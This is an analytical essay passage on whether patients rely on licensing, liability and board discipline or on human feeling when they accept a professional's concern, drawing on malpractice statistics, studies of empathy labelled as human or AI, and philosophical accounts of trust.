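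Experience is plausibly part of the explanation, since people have met their own doctor but not most others. Advisory Board's *See how American trust in healthcare is falling, in 5 charts* (2025) reports that the health research organisation KFF found in January 2025 that 85 percent of adults trusted their own doctor a great deal or a fair amount, down from 93 percent in June 2023. That is far above the 57 percent for doctors in general, though the two questions are worded differently, which may explain some of the gap. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found high and steady trust in people's own healthcare providers in August 2026, at a time when several leaders of American public health agencies had left or lost their jobs.

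Safeguards could still play a modest role. They might give every licensed profession a minimum level of trust, while experience, reputation and the news raise or lower its rating above that minimum.

The standard measures of trust in physicians can't detect such a minimum. *Measuring Patients' Trust in Their Primary Care Providers* (Hall, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) presents a ten-item scale on which patients rate things such as their doctor's skill, honesty, attention, and willingness to put their needs first. No item concerns licences, lawsuits or complaints. This fits a widely used definition of trust, which *Understanding Trust Determinants in a Live Chat Service on Familial Cancer* (Luetke Lanfer, Reifegerste and colleagues, 2023) quotes, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control them. Researchers who start from that definition will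 naturally ask about goodwill and competence and leave out safeguards. The missing items reflect what the researchers meant by trust and don't show what patients have in mind.

### Other reasons to believe the nurse

Luetke Lanfer and her colleagues studied a planned chat service that physicians would run for Germany's government-funded Cancer Information Service. They held interviews and focus groups with the service's advisers, advisers from cancer support groups, and members of the public. The participants wanted the person answering to be competent, well-meaning, honest and human, and they also cared about the institution's reputation. Of these, reputation comes closest to the safeguards, and it resembles what Giddens meant by trusting a system through the person who represents it.

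In person, people also judge trustworthiness from voice, gesture and clothes. Patients' trust in a white coat is hard to use as evidence for or against their reliance on these safeguards. They may take the coat as a sign that its wearer has passed examinations and has a licence to lose, or they may simply have learned to feel safe around white coats, and an impostor would benefit in both cases.

The nurse's manner may matter too. If the man relied mainly on the law to get her out of her chair, he would have little reason to care whether she was surface acting. Groth, Hennig-Thurau and Walsh (2009), in *Customer Reactions to Emotional Labor*, compared employees' and customers' accounts of 285 service encounters. The kind of acting employees did affected how customers evaluated the service, and the effect was stronger when customers correctly detected it.

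A patient has more at stake than a customer, so he might mind more if a nurse fakes her worry, or he might mind less because he only needs her to look at his chart. If he does mind, he may want real feeling for its own sake, or he may take a flat "I'm a little worried" as a sign that she won't be back in ten minutes. In the second case, he cares about sincerity because he doubts that the safeguards are enough.

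### Concern from people without a licence

Many people accept concern from crisis-line volunteers, clergy, and peer supporters (people who help others through troubles they have had themselves), though licensing boards have no authority over most of these helpers. The young man in the Grace Community Church case, for example, had turned to his pastors.

Crisis lines allow a comparison because some use volunteers and others use professionals. Mishara, Daigle and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of the Effects of Telephone Suicide Prevention Help by Volunteers and Professional Paid Staff*, had observers listen in on 1,431 calls to American helplines. Centers staffed by volunteers did better than those staffed by professionals. The volunteers assessed the risk of suicide more often and showed callers more empathy and respect. In a second study, in Quebec, volunteers and paid staff got similar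 results, but the paid staff had no professional degrees. Observers did the rating, so these studies don't measure what callers believed, but they make it unlikely that callers needed to hear about a licence before finding a volunteer's concern credible.

Patients also accept treatment when safeguards are limited or unfamiliar. In Australia, only three complementary medicine professions are fully part of the national registration system, and most participants in *The Regulation of the Complementary Health Sector* were not confident they would know where to complain if a treatment went wrong. Complaints about Chinese medicine rose fivefold after it came under state-based registration. Before then, plenty of people had been seeing practitioners even though they had nowhere obvious to take a complaint.

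These cases show that people can accept concern from someone without a licence, but not that a licence adds nothing when there is one. Unlicensed helpers usually have some other backing. A crisis line, for example, trains and supervises its volunteers, tells them when to call an ambulance, and can dismiss them. The people who use these services are also self-selected, since anyone who would trust only a licensed counsellor wouldn't call.

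Professionals without a licence aren't guaranteed acceptance. Public ratings of the clergy, for example, fell below their previous record low in Gallup's December 2025 poll.

### What the word "human" adds

The nurse is also a human being, and that may matter more to the man than anything a licensing board does. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, on whether people value empathy more when they think it comes from a human. In the first, the researchers told each participant that their partner was either an AI or another participant. The participant described a recent emotional experience, then waited sixty seconds while the partner supposedly wrote a reply. An AI wrote every reply, following instructions to show understanding, share the feeling and express care. Participants who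 thought a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic.

Zhao (2025) notes in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* that the difference was 0.34 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who believed their partner was human would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 60 percent of the time. The effect was modest, but the researchers found it again with replies of different lengths, after different delays, and with other language models. People who thought they were hearing from a human also reported more positive and fewer negative emotions.

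According to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, labeling a reply as human or AI made almost no difference to participants' ratings when the reply mainly showed an understanding of their emotions. When the reply shared the emotion or expressed care, participants rated it higher if they thought it came from a person. Some participants who were told that a person had replied suspected that an AI had helped, and the more they suspected this, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply.

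The researchers also let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person. Many chose to wait for the person, and some did so even when they knew the person would only read their story and not reply.

Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the opening study with a different AI model and 272 participants in the final analysis. The human label again raised empathy ratings, by 0.47 standard deviations. In her smaller sample, suspecting that an AI had helped made no reliable difference. Her replication was a course project and has not been peer reviewed, but it makes it less likely that the original finding was a fluke.

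Participants in these studies preferred to hear from a human, even though that human was only another participant, a stranger with no licence and no duty of care. No one could have punished this stranger for a thoughtless reply. Professional safeguards therefore cannot explain the preference, and the results don't show that people want somebody accountable behind an expression of concern. Those who waited for a silent reader can't have been waiting for protective action either, because the reader was not going to do anything.

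The word "human" also implies that the writer can feel what the reply describes and has spent time writing it. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, emphasizes that people value empathy partly because it takes effort, attention and vulnerability, none of which a chatbot contributes. Outside a laboratory, a human can also be ashamed, lose a job, or face a lawsuit. Participants may have carried over a general expectation that people are held accountable for what they say, even to a setting where nobody would be. The studies can't separate the effect of that expectation from the effects of assuming that the writer has feelings and made an effort. Because they measured how empathic a reply seemed, they also can't show whether anyone would have relied on the writer to act.

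### Adding a profession to the label

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took 65 questions that patients had posted on a medical forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from a chatbot. They showed each of 1,454 participants a single question and reply, and labeled the reply as written by a physician or by a chatbot, sometimes falsely. Participants then rated how much they trusted the reply on a scale from 1 to 5.

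| Who really wrote the reply | Average trust when told "chatbot" | Average trust when told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.76 | 3.12 |
| Chatbot | 3.58 | 3.94 |

Labeling a reply as a physician's added 0.36 points, whichever text people read. The chatbot's text added 0.82 points under either label, more than twice the effect of the physician label. Trained coders who did not know who had written each reply found the physicians' replies more hurried and less reassuring than the chatbot's.

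Participants also rated the replies for empathy, quality and two other things, and the label accounted for more of the variation in trust than in any of these. We would expect this if "physician" suggested something beyond warmth, but that could be medical knowledge, a licence, a career to lose, or simply being human. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not correctly recall the supposed author, which left 978 people in the physician-label groups and only 476 in the chatbot-label groups. If people who had read "chatbot" failed this check more often, the groups may not be fully comparable.

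Labelling advice as AI-written sometimes has very little effect on how people rate it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 641 people to rate relationship advice that was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or unlabelled. Ratings were slightly lower under the AI label, but the differences did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. A second experiment with 500 people also found only limited evidence of a bias against AI. One possible reason is that these participants were judging advice written for somebody else, while Rubin's participants read replies to their own troubles. Festor and colleagues had also picked the texts that earlier readers found most human, which may have made the AI label hard to believe.

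Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that people rate AI wording as more empathic, lower their ratings when they think an AI wrote it, and still tend to prefer human empathy. Three of the review's four authors worked on the nine studies, so the review is not a fully independent check on them.

### Changing the oversight

Other researchers have kept the AI and varied the safeguards around it. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked about a thousand Danes to choose between hypothetical AI systems that would help with hospital decisions. The systems differed in accuracy, explainability, who was responsible for the final decision, and other features. Respondents cared most that a physician remained responsible. This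 is the strongest sign that people value having someone to answer for a decision, although respondents may instead have valued having a medically trained human look at the case.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people about AI systems rather than human professionals. A label certifying that a system had passed an audit raised both trust in the system and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. So people do respond to a safeguard when they are told about it. But the label did not commit anyone to pay compensation or give up a licence, and the systems were not expressing concern.

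Studies conflict on how people respond to clinicians who work with AI. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people's reluctance to use medical AI went away when it only supported a human's decision. But Festor and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Reis and others in which people were less willing to follow medical advice if they thought an AI had helped write it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, a review by Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an American experiment in which people trusted physicians less, and were less inclined to seek their help, when the physicians' profiles mentioned AI-assisted diagnosis.

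A physician who uses AI still has a licence and can still be sued. If people had been relying mainly on those safeguards, the mention of AI should have made little difference. They may instead have worried that the physician would pay less attention.

### The experiment that would separate them

None of these experiments separates the effect of being human from the effect of being answerable. To do that, researchers would have to give every participant the same words and vary the two independently.

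An experiment could have each participant describe a real but mild worry and get the same reply, which expresses concern and promises to check back at six o'clock. The researchers would tell every participant that the speaker passed the same examination, so that a licence doesn't also suggest greater competence. They would then vary what else they say about the speaker.

| | Somebody answers for a broken promise | Nobody answers for a broken promise |
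|---|---|---|
| **Human speaker** | A counselor who can lose her licence and whose clinic must pay compensation | A counselor with the same training, working where no board or court can reach her |
| **AI speaker** | A system whose operator can lose its permit and must pay compensation | The same system, from an operator that no board or court can reach |

Participants would rate how caring the reply seemed, as in Rubin's studies, and also decide whether to arrange a backup, for example by giving up part of their payment to have a second service check on them. Someone who relies on the promise has less reason to pay for that. If safeguards cause people to accept concern, fewer participants in the left-hand column should buy the backup, whether the speaker is human or an AI. If people accept concern because the speaker is human, backup purchases should differ between the rows. Accountability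 might also increase acceptance only for the human, if people see no point in threatening a machine's operator, or only for the AI, if people already take a human's conscience for granted.

A licence and liability are different threats, so a full version would vary them separately and need eight groups. By Zhao's calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as that of Rubin's human label takes about 137 people per group. An effect half that size takes four times as many, or about 550 per group. To be able to compare any two of the eight groups directly, the researchers would then need some 4,400 participants in total.

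Telling participants that nobody can punish the counselor would make them start to think about punishment, so the experiment could show that safeguards *can* change how much people rely on concern without showing that they ordinarily do. Adding a group that hears nothing about licences or liability would help. If this group buys the backup about as rarely as the people whose speaker was accountable, and the people whose speaker was not accountable buy it much more often, then the group had probably been assuming that somebody would answer for the promise. That would be good evidence that people rely on safeguards they cannot name. If the group instead buys the backup about as often as the people whose speaker was not accountable, its members hadn't been counting on the safeguards.

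## How reliably do the safeguards produce protective action?

If licensing boards and courts reliably make professionals act, patients could be right to rely on a professional's concern even if they know little about those safeguards. The evidence for this is better for doctors than for nurses or counselors, and better for hospitals than for consulting rooms, mostly because hospitals keep records that researchers can check years later.

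### How often negligence leads to a claim

The Harvard Medical Practice Study randomly sampled 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984. Reviewers read the records to find injuries caused by medical care and judged which resulted from negligence. Localio, Lawthers, Brennan and colleagues (1991) then matched the patients against statewide data on malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, 8 had filed a claim. After weighting to represent the whole state, the estimated chance that a negligent injury leads to a claim was 1.53 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 0 to 3.2 percent).

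Localio and colleagues also estimated a less bleak ratio for New York, 7.6 negligent injuries per claim (27,179 injuries and 3,570 claims). Most claims in the sample came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury, so the ratio doesn't mean that one in eight negligently injured patients sued.

New York in 1984 was litigious and in the middle of a surge in malpractice claims, so Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the study with 14,700 records from 1992 in two less litigious states. The reviewers found 161 negligent injuries, and 97 percent of those patients did not sue. The estimated chance of a claim was 2.5 percent, or 3.8 percent when the injury caused significant or major disability. Injured patients who didn't sue were more likely than the people who did to be over 75, poor, or on public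 insurance.

Reviewers can misjudge negligence. Richard Anderson, an oncologist who chaired the board of a national malpractice insurer, criticised the Harvard study in *An "Epidemic" of Medical Malpractice?*, though insurers have an interest in the answer. Even if half of the injuries judged negligent in Utah and Colorado weren't, and all the patients who sued were in the other half, the chance of a claim would still be low, at about 5 percent. Charts can also hide negligence, since a reviewer won't notice that a nurse recorded a breathing check but never made it.

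Many claims also come from patients who had no negligent injury. Of the 18 claims that Studdert and colleagues matched to their sample, 14 involved no negligence that the reviewers could find, and 10 involved no injury from medical care. But those 14 claims came from some 14,500 patients, a rate of about 0.1 percent. Patients with a negligent injury were roughly 25 times as likely to make a claim.

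Among injured patients, 0.9 percent of those injured without negligence made a claim (4 of 426), compared with 2.5 percent of those injured through negligence. Once a patient had been injured, having been careful therefore lowered a professional's risk of a claim by less than two percentage points. With only four claims in each group, even that difference could be chance.

### What boards do with complaints

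A medical board can act even when no patient has been injured, and it can take away a doctor's licence, which no insurer can replace, but it seldom does. The Pennsylvania Department of State reports that the state's medical board opened 20,010 cases from 2021 to 2025 and closed 18,447. In that period it revoked 17 licences, suspended 102, accepted the surrender of 108, and issued 125 reprimands. Revocations, suspensions and surrenders made up about 1.2 percent of closed cases, and revocations alone about one in 1,100. Many of the other cases were presumably groundless or trivial, so these figures do not show how many guilty doctors escaped discipline.

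Comparing states gives a better idea of whether boards are lenient. For its *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, the advocacy group Public Citizen used a federal database to count the actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise. Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 physicians and Indiana's took 0.17, according to the top and bottom of the list as reproduced by the Association of Health Care Journalists. Over a 35-year career, a doctor would face a risk of serious discipline of about 6 percent at Ohio's rate and 0.6 percent at Indiana's. Doctors in Ohio probably don't behave ten times as badly as those in Indiana, and Public Citizen attributes the differences to the boards.

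Nursing boards also discipline few of their licensees, under 1 percent a year according to the National Council of State Boards of Nursing.

Boards do look at ordinary care, though, as well as drugs, fraud and sex. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* lists 3,938 new cases in a year, for 65,005 licensees. The main allegation in 2,080 of them was substandard care or prescribing, and quality-of-care problems were the leading cause of action against licensees.

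An investigation can also harm a professional when it ends without a penalty. In a 2024 survey by the medical news site Medscape, as summarised by the trade publication Becker's ASC, nearly a quarter of physicians had been investigated at least once. Patients and families had triggered about 34 percent of the investigations, and other physicians 24 percent. If doctors fear the investigation itself as well as its outcome, the threat is stronger than the number of revocations suggests.

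### The nurse's calculation with real numbers

In the earlier example, helping the man cost the indifferent nurse 100, and discovery would have cost her 50,000. One omission in five harmed the patient, and inquiries traced a quarter of those harms to her, so her chance of discovery was 5 percent per omission. The hospital studies suggest far fewer harms come to light. If 2.5 percent of harmful omissions lead to a claim, her chance of discovery falls to 0.5 percent.

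| Omissions that cause harm | Harms that lead to a claim | The nurse's own loss | Expected cost of doing nothing | What she does (acting costs 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2.5% (Utah and Colorado) | 50,000 | 250 | Acts |
| 1 in 5 | 1.53% (New York) | 50,000 | 153 | Acts |
| 1 in 20 | 2.5% | 50,000 | 63 | Does nothing |
| 1 in 5 | 2.5% | 1,000, with the rest paid by others | 5 | Does nothing |

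In the first two rows, the risk of being sued is still enough to make the nurse get up, but only barely. The last row is probably closest to real life, because employers and insurers pay most damages, and the New York claims were against physicians and hospitals. A nurse who thought only about lawsuits would usually not get up.

The risk of losing her licence might change the answer. Suppose the licence is worth 500,000 to her over a career, and that 1.2 percent of board cases end with the loss of a licence, as they do for Pennsylvania's doctors. She then has reason to act if more than about one omission in 60 leads to a board case. The true rate is probably lower, because few patients know that a board exists, but colleagues also report each other.

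### Whether stronger threats improve care

Researchers can also check directly whether care is better where doctors face more legal risk. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 such studies, which measured risk by factors such as insurance premiums, past claims, and state laws that make suing harder.

| What the studies measured | Studies | No association found | Some or limited evidence of one |
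|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

Sage and Underhill (2020) accepted the answer in their editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, but pointed out how much the studies could have missed. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of risk included the number or cost of claims or the price of insurance, all of which bad care can raise. A hospital may have many lawsuits because it is dangerous, and this would hide any improvement the lawsuits caused. Doctors also tend to know little about their own state's law and get their ideas from rumour and anecdote, so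 a change in the law may not change what they fear.

Very few of the studies compared doctors who could be sued with doctors who couldn't. That comparison matters for the argument about the nurse, which requires only that the threat be large enough. At the original 5 percent chance of discovery, she expected to lose 2,500 (5 percent of 50,000) by doing nothing. Halving the 50,000 would leave an expected loss of 1,250, still far more than 100, so she would behave exactly as before. A study of that change would find no effect, even though the threat was her only reason to act. It would also find no effect if the threat had never influenced her, so studies of somewhat more or less liability cannot distinguish the two cases.

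Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied the standard of care the law requires of doctors rather than the size of the penalties they face. States define negligence differently, and some have changed their definitions. They found evidence in hospital records that treatment may improve when a reform raises the clinical standard, but not that it worsens when a reform arguably excuses lower-quality care. If fear of lawsuits kept quality up, relaxing the standard should lower it. The results fit better if the law helps teach doctors what good care is, and they keep providing it once they have learned.

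Licensing may also work mainly by teaching and selecting people. *Occupational Licensing* (2015), a White House report on many occupations, reviewed twelve studies and found that stricter licensing went with better quality in only two. Those studies mostly compare strict rules with looser ones. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) could more sharply compare licensing with no licensing, because American states and cities began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. It estimated that licensing cut maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. Midwives then often had little formal training, so requiring some could make a large difference. The man in the bed likewise benefits because his nurse has learned what fast breathing after surgery means, but that training gives her no incentive to use what she knows.

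### When the safeguards misfire

A threat can also produce the wrong action. Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests, refer patients or turn them away mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Sage and Underhill describe general gynecologists who send patients to radiologists for mammograms, radiologists who send them on to surgeons for biopsies, and surgeons who send them back. Each referral would look responsible in court. Mello and three other researchers estimated in 2010 that the liability system cost 2 to 3 percent of American health spending, most of it through defensive medicine. The Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns against limits on lawsuits, calls defensive medicine a myth and blames workload and revenue for the extra tests. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a doctor paid for each test can order one for the money and honestly say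 that she worries about being sued.

Defensive practice does not always harm the patient. If the nurse wakes the doctor unnecessarily because she fears a lawsuit, the patient loses little. But if a counselor calls the police on a suicidal client to protect herself, the client could be harmed much more, and could become unwilling to confide in a counselor again.

The therapists in *Tarasoff* had told the court that a duty to warn might make patients stop talking. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested whether the duty had done harm. States adopted it at different times and in different forms, so he could compare each state with itself over time while accounting for changes in other states. He found that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 percent. His explanation is that some potentially violent people avoid treatment that would have prevented the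 violence, because they know the therapist may have to warn others.

A 5 percent increase in homicides is surprisingly large. The sociologist Jeffrey Swanson has estimated that serious mental illness accounts for only about 4 percent of violence in the United States. People can see a therapist without being seriously ill, but for the estimate to hold, people who avoided therapy because of the law and then killed someone would have to account for about one homicide in twenty. Legal researchers also disagree about which states have such a duty, partly because it is unclear whether a court's hint that it would follow *Tarasoff* amounts to one. Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, while Herbert and others had counted 27 in 2002. The estimate is best taken as a warning that a duty to act on what patients disclose can reduce what they disclose, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

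Safeguards can also fail across a whole hospital. The *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013), by the barrister Robert Francis, covers Stafford Hospital in central England from 2005 to 2009. Patients lay in soiled sheets for long periods, got no help with eating, and couldn't reach their water, though the nurses and doctors were on professional registers and could have been struck off. Francis blamed managers who had put finances and national targets ahead of care, a shortage of nurses, and a culture that tolerated poor standards. Outside regulators missed or underrated the problem for years while relatives complained.

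Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, did report that senior nurses were having staff falsify waiting times, and colleagues threatened her for it. In the incentive example, such threats raise the cost of acting. If speaking up costs a nurse 5,000 in hostility and lost prospects instead of 100, a penalty of 50,000 will motivate her only if the chance of discovery exceeds 10 percent. The pressure from colleagues was immediate, but the professional sanctions took years. The Nursing and Midwifery Council struck off two senior emergency nurses in 2013. In 2014 a court fined the organisation that ran the hospital £200,000 over a diabetic patient who died in 2007 after staff failed to give her insulin. The money came from a public health service, so it is hard to say whom the fine was meant to deter.

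### What else gets the nurse out of her chair

Still, most patients do get the care they need. Studdert and colleagues put negligent injuries at between 0.8 and 1 per 100 hospital stays in each of the four states with comparable data. Some omissions do no harm, so carelessness must be more common than these injuries. But if nurses and doctors acted only when the threat of a lawsuit made it worthwhile, we would expect far more injuries.

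Much of professionals' protective action must come from something other than the safeguards. Sage and Underhill list the obvious candidates: physicians care about their patients, enjoy mastering their field, want to help their teams, and value their reputations. They add that a lack of external motivation may not be the root cause of most errors. A nurse who misses a warning sign has more often forgotten to check, misread a chart, or been busy with another patient than decided not to bother. The threat of a penalty does little to prevent forgetting, though it may push a hospital to hire more staff.

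The law may also support these other motives. Nurses learn the standard of care in training that a licensing board requires, and their colleagues judge them by it. Removing the law might therefore weaken nurses' habits over a generation, even if it had no immediate effect. None of the malpractice studies follows professionals for long enough, or examines a large enough reduction in legal liability, to test this.

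Defenders of the argument can also reply that deterrence matters most for the worst conduct. A patient can't tell whether a nurse should have called the doctor at two o'clock, but he can tell that she was drunk or that she hit him. Such conduct is more likely to be discovered, insurers are less willing to pay for it, and boards are more willing to revoke a licence over it. The threat of these consequences might therefore prevent a good deal of abuse even if it does little about ordinary lapses.

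This is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody can count the assaults that a licence prevented. The safeguard also fails when an abuser can pass off abuse as care. Larry Nassar, a licensed physician who treated American gymnasts, sexually abused patients for years under the pretence of medical treatment, and some who complained were told his treatment was proper. Patients who can't judge their care may not recognise even gross abuse.

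### Whether duties crowd out concern

If professionals protect people mostly out of goodwill, it matters whether legal duties weaken that goodwill. Economists say that outside pressure "crowds out" an existing motive when it weakens it, and "crowds in" the motive when it strengthens it. Sage and Underhill worry that liability, like other financial incentives, may crowd out the internal motives for good care. They write that doctors who feel blame and shame over a claim treat it almost like a criminal accusation. These doctors become less open about errors, which also makes the errors less likely to be discovered.

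In *The Domains of Loyalty*, DeMott (2021) defends fiduciary law but takes the evidence for crowding out seriously. The economist Bruno Frey found in laboratory experiments that offering people more money can reduce their inner motivation to do a task. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that people working under a binding contract attributed each other's cooperation to the contract, and so trusted each other less afterwards. A patient might similarly attribute a nurse's concern to her duty and learn nothing about the nurse from it.

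But Frey also found crowding in, when people see outside pressure as supporting what they already wanted to do. DeMott thinks fiduciary law works this way because it uses moral words such as "loyalty" and "betrayal". She also cites the economist Samuel Bowles, who argued that law can reduce people's fear of being exploited by rule-breakers. Sage and Underhill cite the same 2008 paper by Bowles for the opposite concern, that incentives undermine moral motives. Both points are in the paper, and which effect is stronger seems to depend on the message the incentive sends.

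DeMott also argues that crowding out matters less for fiduciaries because the people who depend on them have to trust somebody. The law requires a fiduciary to act "as if" she were trustworthy, whatever her motives, so even a sceptical client can deal with her. DeMott asks why, if the law does displace some private motives, we should assume that those motives were kind.

Evidence from finance shows that a legal duty can change how professionals treat people who can't easily judge the service. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi studied one large American company's sales of deferred annuities, a retirement product, from 2013 to 2015. Brokers owe their clients a fiduciary duty in some states but not others, so the researchers compared counties on either side of state borders, using investment advisers, who owe the duty everywhere, as a control. Brokers under the duty sold products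 whose risk-adjusted returns were a quarter of a percentage point higher.

The annuity study's result is harder to apply to the nurse. Brokers are mainly tempted to sell products that pay them more, and every sale leaves a record. If the nurse gives in to her main temptation and stays in her chair, there may be no record, and her duty to get up is mostly one of care, not loyalty. The study also measured what brokers sold but not why, so it can't show whether the brokers' duty made them more loyal or only more careful. DeMott accepts that it may or may not have reinforced their own motives.

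In one of the studies she discusses, Iris Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck found that the worst legal regime can be one that enforces agreements just enough for people to drop their guard but too little to stop the dishonest from profiting. Dishonest people then become more common. Malpractice law, with perhaps one claim for every forty or more negligent injuries, could be a regime of this kind if patients trusted their nurses because of it. But most patients know so little about the law that they have probably dropped their guard for other reasons.

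## Is accountability enough if the professional feels nothing?

Even if the safeguards exposed every omission and someone was severely penalized for each one, an objector could still say that something is missing when the nurse feels nothing. Malpractice statistics can't refute this objection, because the objector disputes the premise that patients mainly need protective action.

Two invented doctors illustrate the dispute. Their patient, Ruth, is 58, always tired, and losing weight. Dr. Lind feels nothing for her patients, but she reads every test result on the day it arrives, phones about the bad ones before she goes home, and finds out why when someone misses a scan. Dr. Amari adores her patients and thinks about Ruth on the drive home, but she is six weeks behind on test results and hasn't read Ruth's abnormal blood count. Both doctors have told Ruth, "I'm worried about you," and Dr.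 Amari means it, while Dr. Lind is surface acting.

If Ruth has cancer, she is much better off with Dr. Lind. So feeling without action is worth little, which hardly anybody denies. But the two doctors differ in diligence as well as warmth, so comparing them can't show that feeling adds nothing. To find out whether it does, we have to ask what Ruth would gain if Dr. Lind were just as careful and also cared about her.

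### Relying on a commitment

The philosopher Annette Baier argued that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill, not just to expect them to behave in a certain way. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept late one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them. On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, you don't trust someone when you merely count on them to act selfishly, however sure you are that they will.

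If Dr. Lind phones only because she fears the medical board, Ruth is counting on the doctor's self-interest. If Baier is right, Ruth can then rely on Dr. Lind but perhaps can't trust her.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued that commitment, rather than goodwill or any other motive, distinguishes trust from reliance. On her account, you trust someone to do something when you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet it. You distrust them when you believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch because he misjudges quantities, and you have come to rely on his leftovers. If he eats everything one day, you go hungry, but he hasn't let you down, because he never undertook to feed you.

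This gives Ruth a way to trust Dr. Lind without knowing what she feels. By taking Ruth on as a patient, Dr. Lind committed herself to following up the tests she orders, and if she forgot one, Ruth could fairly feel betrayed. Ruth should distrust Dr. Amari about test results, even though she doesn't doubt Dr. Amari's affection. According to Lewendon-Evans's *How To Be Trustworthy*, a review of Hawley's 2019 book of the same name, commitment is central to Hawley's account. Being trustworthy means avoiding commitments that one won't meet, which takes restraint in making promises as well as effort in keeping them. Dr. Amari therefore makes things worse when she says, "Call me any time, day or night," because she is unlikely to keep that promise.

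A defender of Baier can reply that trust requires competence as well as goodwill, so Ruth shouldn't trust Dr. Amari with her blood tests on either view. The disagreement is about Dr. Lind, and here Hawley seems closer to how people treat professionals. A patient whose surgeon left a swab inside him is indignant whether or not the surgeon cared about him.

Still, Hawley's account doesn't settle what a doctor has committed herself to. If the commitment covers only tests, calls and referrals, Dr. Lind meets it in full. But the AMA's principles ask for competent care "with compassion". If Dr. Lind has committed to that too, Ruth also relies on her for goodwill, and Baier's condition becomes part of the commitment.

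The philosopher Jonathan Tallant argues against Hawley's account in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, then suggests a repair. Hawley herself doubted that her account extends to organisations, mainly because, according to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), she thought the distinction between trust and reliance didn't apply to groups. If Hawley was right, Ruth can trust Dr. Lind but can only rely on the hospital that employs her, and people can at most rely on a company that runs a chatbot.

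Kerasidou (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the ongoing need for empathy, compassion and trust in healthcare*, gives a reason to want goodwill even where rules are good. Rules protect patients from negligence, but a trusting relationship always involves some uncertainty, and she holds that only a belief in the other person's abilities and good will justifies accepting it. Ruth faces a lot of this uncertainty, because no guideline covers every combination of symptoms and no inspector can tell whether Dr. Lind thought about hers for one minute or ten. Sanctions apply only to omissions that somebody can identify, so the doctor's own motives have to prevent the rest. But those motives could be pride in her work or a strict sense of duty, and Kerasidou doesn't show that they have to include warmth.

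### What a cold doctor may miss

Dr. Lind would have fitted in well at an American hospital in 1960. William Osler, one of the founders of modern medicine, wrote in 1906 that a physician should be so calm that his heart rate stays steady at terrible sights, and thought this would help him see into the patient's inner life. By the 1950s and 1960s the profession's ideal was "detached concern", which meant that doctors should suppress their feelings and that their concern should come from a duty to heal.

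The psychiatrist Jodi Halpern attacked the ideal of detached concern in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001). *Your pain is not mine*, a critique of clinical empathy, defines affective empathy as an emotional response to what someone else feels or to their situation, and cognitive empathy as the capacity to understand another person's state of mind from her perspective. Detached concern assumed that a doctor could have cognitive empathy without affective empathy. Halpern argues that affective empathy guides cognitive empathy, because a doctor's feelings influence what she can imagine about the patient's experience.

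She supports this with observational studies of doctors talking to patients. Before patients bring up something emotional, they hint at it, often with a gesture. If the doctor answers the hint with a question but shows no response in her face or posture, the patient doesn't go on. If she does show a response, the patient tells her more, which makes her more likely to get the diagnosis right.

Suppose Ruth says that she hasn't felt like cooking, and touches her throat. Dr. Lind asks about her appetite, which is a good question, and Ruth says it's fine. An equally careful doctor who was moved by the gesture might have leaned forward and waited, and Ruth might have said that she can no longer swallow bread and has been hiding it from her daughter.

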